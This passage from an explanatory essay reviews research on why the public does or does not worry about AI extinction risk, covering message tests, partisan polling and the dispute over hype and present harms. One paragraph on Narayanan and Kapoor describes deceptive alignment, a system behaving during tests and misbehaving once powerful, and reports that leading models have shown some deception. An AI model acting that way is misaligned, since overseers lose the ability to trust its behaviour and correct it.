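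Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people concentrate on the victims and overlook the generations who would never be born. The zebra version supports the first part, since people probably feel less for zebras and so pay more attention to the loss of the species. The reminder gives weaker support to the second part. People told to consider the long term can also guess what answer the researchers might want, and half of the British participants who read the reminder still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. Describing a near-perfect future does more than remind people of future generations, because it also changes what extinction would destroy.

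People who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so Schubert and colleagues suggest that more reflection might bring people closer to Parfit's view. But philosophers who have reflected at length still disagree about whether it is bad for possible future people never to exist, so caring only about the people who would die isn't a calculation error.

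Most of the control group thought the difference in badness between normal life and the death of 80% of humanity was greater than the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. That may explain why voters give extinction no special weight, but it can't explain why they would neglect catastrophic risk in general.

### Why concern may not become action

If people set priorities only by likelihood and harm, changing their views on these should change their priorities. In the experiment with the city of one million, Coleman and colleagues also asked participants to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five other causes, such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 (for the other cause) to +3 (for preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 among those who had thought about the city first. This difference was too small to distinguish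 from chance. The lesson on multiplying likelihood by harm didn't change priorities either.

The researchers suspect that these priorities are relatively fixed. They also mention that people may feel a stronger duty to relieve current suffering, though they did not carefully measure this sense of duty.

Yudkowsky offers a social explanation based on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of the participants who waited alone, 75% left to report the smoke. When three participants waited together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. Only 10% of participants reported it when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In an unclear situation, people look at others to see whether there is an emergency, and people trying to look calm reassure one another. Voters who think AI might be dangerous could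 be doing the same when they see their neighbours carry on as usual. However, a few minutes in a smoky room is very different from years of public debate, and Yudkowsky calls this only one possible component of the answer.

He also warns readers against using his list of biases as a weapon, because any uncomfortable true idea will resemble some psychological error. He advises showing that someone has the facts wrong before explaining why they went wrong. This applies to claims that people neglect a risk as much as to claims that they panic about it.

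### Why messages about extinction might fail

Campaigners want to know whether talking about extinction persuades people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it mostly doesn't, and blames three psychological barriers. The paper points out that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement, and that few people searched Google for "AI extinction" during that time. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The paper acknowledges that search data are volatile and a limited guide to what people care about.

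One possible explanation for this neglect is that people avoid thinking about their own death. It draws on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs and self-esteem. A message that everyone will die could therefore get people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it.

People also tend to underestimate how large something will become if it keeps doubling, which is called exponential growth bias. Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year. Someone who expects it to grow every month by the same amount as in the first would predict that it will be only 13 times larger. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes stories about AI systems rapidly improving themselves feel unrealistic.

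The remaining barrier is a lack of relevant personal experience. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but a parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues consider *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, an exception because many people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

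Proponents of this view say they inferred it from research on other subjects and have no direct experiments on AI. Their argument about exponential growth implies that people would worry more if they knew how soon powerful AI might arrive. In March 2024, Anil Menon and his co-author Zhang told three groups of people that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those given the early dates were not significantly more alarmed. Misjudging when AI will arrive therefore doesn't seem to be why people are calm about jobs, though they might react differently to an AI takeover.

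Terror management theory has serious problems, because some of its experiments have failed to replicate. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others do something neutral. After a distraction, everyone rates an essay that praises or criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who thought about death will prefer the patriotic essay more strongly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports a set of failed replications. *Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) describes a replication of a related experiment with 128 volunteers, which found no effect of thinking about death.

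Reviews suggest that journals published too many chance results. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results on whether the effect of being reminded of death depends on which social norm people have in mind. The average effect was 0.34, or about a third of the typical variation between individuals. After corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed more than 600 studies for *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025). They think that some of the effects are real, but that most of the studies were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise researchers to assume a correlation of 0.18, which would account for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror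 Management* (2025) goes further and suggests that their review could be the end of terror management theory.

Terror management researchers usually assume that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that the thoughts return later. Rife and colleagues collected data from 22 laboratories in 11 countries for a *Registered Replication Report* (2025). *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* notes that they found the reverse, since thoughts of death came to mind more readily straight after the reminder than after a delay. Even a successful replication would be indirect evidence, because liking a patriotic essay is very different from rejecting a warning about AI. Avoiding thoughts of death is therefore a weak explanation for any failure of extinction messages.

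### A test of eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on any of these theories. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. They picked the message that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to.

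This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from giving every message a high rating. Researchers often analyse the choices with a statistical model, but simple counting shows the idea. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages and choose as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score (best minus worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
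| Jobs | 45 | 8 | +37 |
| Children | 35 | 12 | +23 |
| Weapons | 12 | 30 | −18 |
| Extinction | 8 | 50 | −42 |

In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective way to engage the public and that campaigns should start with jobs and children.

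The ranking may well be right, but the method can't show that extinction messages are ineffective. The scores in the invented example add up to zero because each person picks one best and one worst message, so even a persuasive message can score below zero. If 10% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, and the four messages raised that share to 24%, 22%, 18% and 16%, the table could look exactly as it does. It could also look the same if all four messages put people off. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to include a group that reads no message and measure what people believe or do afterwards.

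An informal pilot study by Noah Wilson suggests that reading a warning can make people more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. After a three-minute article about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), 52% of his readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about these risks. The true share could be lower, because people who have just read a warning may feel that they ought to report more concern.

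The comparison between themes also depends on a few messages. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the mental health theme's average score, which was about zero without it. One badly worded message could also have lowered the average for existential risk. The contrast between concrete present harms and abstract future ones doesn't fit the full ranking either, because weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, ranked above both inequality and mental health.

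The test's team works in advocacy and policy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction from AI seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to do badly. But Seismic's earlier surveys had already pointed them towards jobs and relationships, and the new results support the strategy they recommend.

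People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial in Britain in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. Jobs, which came first in the American test, scored only 58.

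A campaign with room for only one message probably shouldn't choose extinction, but campaigns can also combine messages. In focus groups run by the consultancy Engagious, a story that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and ended with catastrophe (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

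## The view that people follow their group and the figures they trust

Few people know enough about a new technology to judge its dangers themselves. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how chatbots such as ChatGPT work (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Participants chose from three options, with a chance of a small payment for a correct answer. Only 24% correctly answered that chatbots work by prediction, less than the third expected from random guessing. Yet 90% expected AI either to destroy jobs or to create them.

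Those opinions can't have come from technical understanding, so many of them probably came from other people. Borrowing an opinion is often sensible. Most people who believe a medicine is safe, for example, are trusting a doctor. When experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, people can use political loyalty and shared values to decide quickly whom to trust. If they do this, their concern about catastrophe should change when the figures they trust change their message, even if the technology stays the same.

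### How messages become opinions

The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known version of this idea in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people receive messages from politicians, experts and journalists and accept some of them. When a pollster asks a question, they answer by sampling from the messages they have accepted.

People who follow the news closely receive more messages. Whether they accept a message depends on their values and loyalties, but they can reject it for coming from the wrong side only if they know which side it comes from. They learn this from elite cues. For example, a Democrat might find it plausible that AI needs no new regulation until she learns that a Republican president thinks so.

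In Zaller's model, the chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the message comes from the opposing party. People who ignore politics have a 10% chance of receiving it and a 90% chance of then accepting it, so their chance of changing their minds is 9%. People who follow politics closely have a 90% chance of receiving it but only a 20% chance of accepting it, which gives 18%. For people in between, chances of 50% and 60% give 30%. Zaller therefore expected people who pay moderate attention to politics to be the most likely to change their minds.

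He also thought that most people have no settled opinion before a pollster asks for one. Carol, the launderette owner, may have accepted four worrying ideas about AI and two reassuring ones. If she answers with the first idea that comes to mind, and each of the six is equally likely to come first, she will sound worried in two thirds of interviews. Seeing an alarming headline that morning would make a worried answer more likely.

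People's answers to questions about AI can change within months. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more than a thousand Americans answered twice, about four months apart, whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be good or bad. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.64, so many people gave a different answer the second time. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have answered carelessly.

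Zaller's best-known evidence concerns the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties mostly supported the war, Americans who paid more attention to politics supported it more, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals opposed the war while attentive conservatives still supported it. Less attentive people were much less divided. This pattern fits the model well, although attentive people had also learned more about the war itself.

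### Values as a filter

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues argue that people fit their beliefs about a danger to their view of how society should work, a theory they call cultural cognition. People do this because it is easier to believe that something they admire is also good for society. Individualists, for example, tend to dismiss the risks of technology because accepting them would justify restrictions on business. People with hierarchical values also tend to dismiss these risks because they hear the warnings as attacks on those in charge. People with egalitarian or communitarian values are more willing to believe the warnings because they already suspect industry of creating inequality and acting in its own interest.

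Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested the theory on nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of atoms and molecules. They published the results in *Nature Nanotechnology* the following year. In some polls from that time, about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Those who had heard more liked it more, so several researchers expected the public to view nanotechnology more favorably as people learned about it.

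In December 2006, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,862 Americans, chosen at random from a larger panel. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph about its possible benefits, such as faster computers and better treatments for disease, and one about its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then said whether they thought the risks or the benefits were greater.

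Reading the two paragraphs divided people by their values and did not make them more favourable overall. Compared with people of similar values who had read only the definition, hierarchical individualists were more likely to think that the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed the risks, and egalitarian communitarians were more likely to think the opposite. The researchers also concluded that familiarity had not made people like nanotechnology. Individualistic values seemed to make people both more interested in it and more favourable towards it.

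In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2007) reported that people's feelings about nanotechnology predicted their views of its risks and benefits better than any other factor. This finding matches the research on affect, and the paper also offers an explanation of where some of those feelings come from.

The two paragraphs did not mention any party, politician or expert, so the participants had nobody to follow. The experiment is therefore good evidence that values affect how people read an argument, but only indirect evidence that people copy those they trust. It divided about 350 participants into four types, an average of fewer than 90 per type. The risk it described, from breathing in particles, is also very different from a risk of extinction, which would kill people whatever their values.

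### How first opinions affect later ones

James Druckman and Toby Bolsen's 2011 article *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* describes experiments on what happens after people form a first opinion about a technology. The experiments covered genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon useful in electronics and solar panels.

Some participants read an argument for nanotubes that stressed cheaper energy, and others read an argument against them that stressed health. In some versions the researchers added a supporting fact, such as, for the energy argument, a study finding that nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells. The arguments changed people's opinions, but they were hardly any more persuasive with facts added.

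In one study, researchers asked people for their views on genetically modified food and, about ten days later, showed them favourable, unfavourable and neutral information about it. People who already supported the food found the favourable information more convincing, while opponents found the unfavourable information more convincing. Each side also thought the neutral information, which was about economic effects, supported its own view.

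Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether it supports what one already believes. If people react to AI in the same way, whoever reaches them first has a large advantage. Someone who first hears that warnings of extinction from AI are a marketing trick may see every later warning the same way.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reviewed the research on climate change and argued that much of it fits people who are trying to be accurate but trust different sources as well as it fits people who are defending a belief. A conservative who doubts a climate report may want the truth but think the scientists are biased. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a more trusted messenger should persuade someone who wants to be accurate but may not persuade someone who is defending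 a belief.

Politicians and campaigners can also make people doubt scientific evidence by treating it as political. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) reports experiments on nanotubes and fracking in which warning people about such attempts beforehand weakened their effect and made information about scientific consensus more persuasive. The second finding would be harder to apply to the risk of extinction from AI, where there is no consensus to report.

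### Why AI had not divided voters by 2024

AI was slow to become a partisan issue. When Battiston and colleagues began their research, parties in Europe and the United States rarely mentioned AI or automation in their programmes or on social media. To find out why, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in three countries in October and November 2024.

Participants read one of three statements from a fictitious politician, except for a control group, which read nothing. In one statement he predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, in another he predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and in a balanced version he called the future uncertain and promised to do some of both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements.

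In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. These are the changes, in percentage points, among people who read each statement:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

The statements mostly moved people away from their earlier beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one made optimists more worried about jobs. The effects did not differ significantly between people on the left and right. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little reason to campaign on AI, because doing so makes voters' views more moderate and makes voters less willing to act.

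The evidence that people became less willing to act is mixed, because the pessimistic statement didn't have that effect. The effects were also short-lived. A couple of months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in the policies participants wanted.

The fictitious politician also had no party, so participants heard arguments about AI without the cue that matters most in Zaller's model. The arguments were about jobs, not catastrophe. The study shows that voters don't automatically split when a politician talks about AI, but it didn't test what they do when a leader they love or hate takes a side. The survey ended just before Donald Trump was elected to a second term, and his administration soon took a side on AI.

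### How Americans began to split

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, a large gap had opened, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Pew Research Center asks a milder question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew's results up to June 2025, and Roser gives those for June 2026.

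| Question and group | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: liberals | 42% | – | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: conservatives | 45% | – | 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life: Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life: Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |

Republicans were at first 13 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in daily life. Democrats later became seven points more likely to be concerned, because their worry grew while Republicans' fell. Only liberals changed their views about AI ending humanity.

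YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, whereas Pew recruits its panel at random. A 19-point rise among liberals is still too large to be sampling error. But the polls interviewed different people each time, and some Americans may have started or stopped calling themselves liberal in between. So neither survey shows how many people changed their minds.

Another poll from September 2026, which YouGov ran for *The Economist*, found a wider gap. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, so Republicans may be the unusual group.

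The size of the partisan gap depends a lot on the question. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology of any kind causing the end of the human race. Using data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. "The risks of AI" can mean anything from electricity bills to extinction, and Democrats and Republicans may be thinking of different risks when they answer.

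### Which cues could explain the split

The most obvious possible explanation is the change of president. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, and that two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. In between, the Trump administration promoted AI as a matter of national competitiveness and reversed earlier federal oversight. Democrats could have become suspicious of AI because the administration supported it, without knowing anything about the technology. The timing also fits the fall in concern among Republicans, most or all of which had happened by June 2025.

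However, the share of conservatives who worry about the end of humanity has barely changed, when it should have fallen if Republican voters simply followed their leaders. Republican voters haven't embraced deregulation either. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 53% of Republicans said in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 58% said so that summer. The administration has also pushed for federal rules that would override state AI laws, but the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found overwhelming opposition to this among voters of both parties in three 2025 surveys.

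Defenders of Zaller's model could reply that Republican voters received mixed cues because some prominent Republicans also want strict rules. That may be true, but there are so many politicians and commentators that researchers can find a cue to fit almost any change in opinion. They can test the explanation only if they name the cue before they look at the polls.

Warnings from the heads of AI companies may also have influenced public opinion. When Engagious (2026) tested arguments that relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, liberals found them fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In Zaller's terms, both groups received the message but only liberals accepted it. Industry figures issued new warnings in September 2026, the month of YouGov's two polls. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also came after the warnings, so any effect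 may not have been limited to the United States.

The September warnings can't explain the rise among Democrats in Pew's figures, because Pew finished its interviews in June. Company heads had also given such a warning in May 2023, when they signed the statement on extinction, yet liberals were no more worried than conservatives that year. Liberals may have become more receptive since then, or they may have needed to hear the message more often, but nobody has shown that either happened.

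The split may have causes besides cues. In a March poll by YouGov (2026), 18% of very liberal Americans said they used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. People who use AI less are more pessimistic about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of those who hadn't used it in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. But Democrats and Republicans in that survey used AI about equally often, so use probably doesn't explain the gap between the parties. Slightly more Democrats (81%) than Republicans (72%) had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

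The polls show that a gap opened while one party was championing AI, but it is a conjecture that the president or the company heads caused it. Zaller's work on Vietnam suggests a way to test this. If divided leaders caused the gap, it should be widest among people who follow politics closely and small among those who ignore it. If people are reacting to their own experience of AI, their attention to politics should matter much less.

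### Distrust of companies and the government

A partisan gap in worry about AI may reflect Democrats' opinion of the people who build AI and those who are supposed to regulate it, rather than any disagreement about the technology. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) supports this interpretation. The table shows how many people had little or no confidence in each institution.

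| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |

Democrats and Republicans swapped places in how much they trusted the government to regulate AI after the presidency changed hands, a shift that is hard to explain by anything that happened in AI. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54% trusted the European Union to do so.

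The gap between the parties also tends to be larger on subjects they already argued about before AI. These are the answers that Democrats and Republicans gave in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
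| AI will have a negative impact on jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI will have a negative impact on privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the United States | 41% | 36% | 5 |

With samples of this size, a gap of up to about seven points could be due to chance. The survey therefore gives no clear evidence that Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI's overall impact, even though they disagree strongly about regulation and the environment.

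The objection is weaker for YouGov's question about the end of humanity, which names a specific outcome. Some liberals may still express concern as a protest against technology companies. But whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how careful the companies are and how well the government supervises them, so someone who loses confidence in both has reason to think the danger has grown.

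By the same reasoning, conservatives should have become less worried about extinction as Republicans grew more confident in the government and the companies, but they did not. Either changes in trust have little effect on this worry, or something else alarmed conservatives enough to offset their growing trust. A survey could separate distrust from fear of the technology by asking people how likely a catastrophe would be if a government they trusted were in charge.

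## The dispute over hype, extinction and present harms

Some of the people who most distrust AI companies also distrust warnings of extinction, partly because company heads have signed them. In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed it, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

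Some critics of the statement argue that present harms should come first, others argue that AI is overhyped, and others expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to keep control of it. People who accept the danger disagree about whether it competes with present harms for attention or grows out of them.

### Extinction as a distraction from present harms

The complaint about distraction is older than ChatGPT. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Hospitals and courts had adopted such systems, but there was no agreed way to measure their lasting effects on people. They wanted researchers to find out, for example, whether police who used old crime data to predict crimes were overpolicing marginalised communities.

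Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars thought that popular stories about AI kept the public from understanding what the technology could currently do. The researchers did not survey the public itself.

About a month after the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The editorial is quoted here from a reply by the philosopher Huw Price, *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

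The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case that summer in *AI Causes Real Harm* (2023). They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They accused company laboratories of publishing "pseudoscientific research reports" that misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They also denied that language models understand or reason, so they argued both that present harms should come first and that AI is overhyped. They believe all-powerful machines are a fantasy, and if they are right, regulators lose nothing by ignoring that risk.

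These writers disagree about who is being distracted. Crawford and Calo worried about researchers, and Hanna and Bender mainly about regulators. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) is about everyone else, and warns that misinformation and threats to privacy "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". Headline experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's can test only whether readers are distracted. Testing the claim about regulators would require, for example, comparing how many staff they assigned to discrimination cases before and after the extinction warnings.

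### Whether the warnings help AI companies

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In the 1950s, tobacco executives responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives instead emphasise future dangers, which makes present harms look small and makes the companies look like the only ones who can control the technology.

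He points out that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the extinction statement, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

This order of events fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave politicians a reason to think about more powerful AI. The companies can't have invented the fear in 2023 if Crawford and Calo were already complaining about it in 2016. They may still have exploited it, and Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives probably noticed that the story worked rather than agreeing on it in secret.

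The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* (2023) adds that many prominent supporters of regulation have ties to established AI companies, whose competitors can copy the published research behind ChatGPT. Strict rules might keep those competitors out of the market. However, a company that wants to protect its product from regulation takes a risk by telling governments that the product could kill everyone.

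Even a clear motive would not settle whether the warnings are true. Suppose a locksmith who wants to sell a shop owner a lock tells her that her back door is easy to force. She shouldn't rely on his word alone, but the door may be weak, and she can check by pushing it or by asking a neighbour who doesn't sell locks. Altman's warnings likewise deserve little weight by themselves, since he might give them whether or not he believed them. Altman's interests have no bearing on the same warning from Hinton, who was an emeritus professor when he signed.

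### Overhyped or ordinary

Hanna and Bender developed their argument in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. According to the science writer John Horgan (*An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*), they treat stories of doom as an especially clever form of hype, because the stories make AI seem extraordinarily powerful and imply that everyone must trust its makers to keep it safe.

Bender still held this view in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since researchers coined it in a grant proposal in the 1950s, and that people apply it to unrelated technologies, from chess programs to chatbots. She calls chatbots a "parlor trick" and explains that people make sense of language by imagining the mind behind it, and can't easily stop when there isn't one. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA,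 a program that used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was a program but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

This is a good explanation of why people might overrate a chatbot's conversation, but it can't explain the recent results in mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Other software had checked many of the proofs line by line, and those checks don't depend on a reader imagining a mind behind the text. A journalist writing for Quanta Magazine (2026) began reporting on AI in mathematics expecting hype and a few niche uses, but concluded that fundamental change was coming.

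In 2023, Hanna and Bender objected that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody could test whether its models solved problems that were not in that data. This objection does not apply to a correct proof of an open conjecture, because there was no earlier proof to copy.

The broad overhype claim, that language models can't do difficult intellectual work, is therefore wrong, but narrower versions may still be right. Companies can exaggerate how reliable their products are, and some have hidden the people who do the work. Bender mentions Amazon's "just walk out" shops, where workers in India handled payments that customers thought were automatic. And an AI system's skill at mathematics doesn't show that it could or would take over the world.

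*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes an argument that people often confuse with the claim that AI is overhyped. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed daily life enormously. They accept that AI will probably keep growing more capable indefinitely, but doubt that it will transform society suddenly or escape human control.

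They expect slow change because inventing a method takes much less time than turning it into products and getting organisations to use them well. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, until owners redesigned buildings and work around electric power. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI by August 2024, most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

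They expect people to keep control because organisations try out a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws on the way. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This argument works well for systems that fail openly, but less well for a system that behaves during tests and misbehaves once it has power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI will help solve. Their disagreement with people who expect a takeover is largely about whether testers will improve at detecting deception faster than AI systems improve at hiding it.

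In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a critic who agrees with them that the economic data so far look like those of a normal technology. But he is so worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons that he wants "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to such attacks.

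The critic's position is reasonable, because slow economic change does not rule out a sudden disaster. An accounting firm may need years to reorganise itself around AI, but someone who wants to attack a power grid with it doesn't have to wait for that to happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that these predictions are already failing. It also suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it is no better a reason to reject the essay than a company's profits are to reject a warning.

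### The case for a plain warning

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the danger is real and that people should say so plainly. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system far more capable than people would pursue those goals even if this killed everyone, and that humanity would not get a second try. They want governments to stop the development of such systems worldwide. Their conclusion depends on every step of the argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the assumption that a very capable system would gain enough power to be dangerous.

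Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the institute's view of technology with that of the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research. Hanna's institute sees technology as political and thinks not building something is sometimes the right choice. The two institutes disagree about what AI might do, but both can imagine not building it. The paper also examines Marc Andreessen, who treats technological progress as good in itself.

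People who favour plain warnings often cite experts who share their worry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put it at 10% to 25%.

A list of worried experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show what share of the field agrees. To take invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious. Suppose also that 350 prominent people would certainly sign a warning if it were serious, and that there is a 70% chance that 350 would sign one even if it weren't, because the field is large. After seeing the warning, this person should raise the estimate only to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7), or about 7%. A warning that was likely to appear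 anyway should not change anyone's mind very much.

Surveys are more informative because they also include researchers who aren't worried. In a 2023 survey cited in the same paper, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

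Because experts are divided, their warnings are weak evidence that a catastrophe is coming. The division is a bigger problem for people who call the risk negligible, since they have to explain why so many researchers in the field are wrong.

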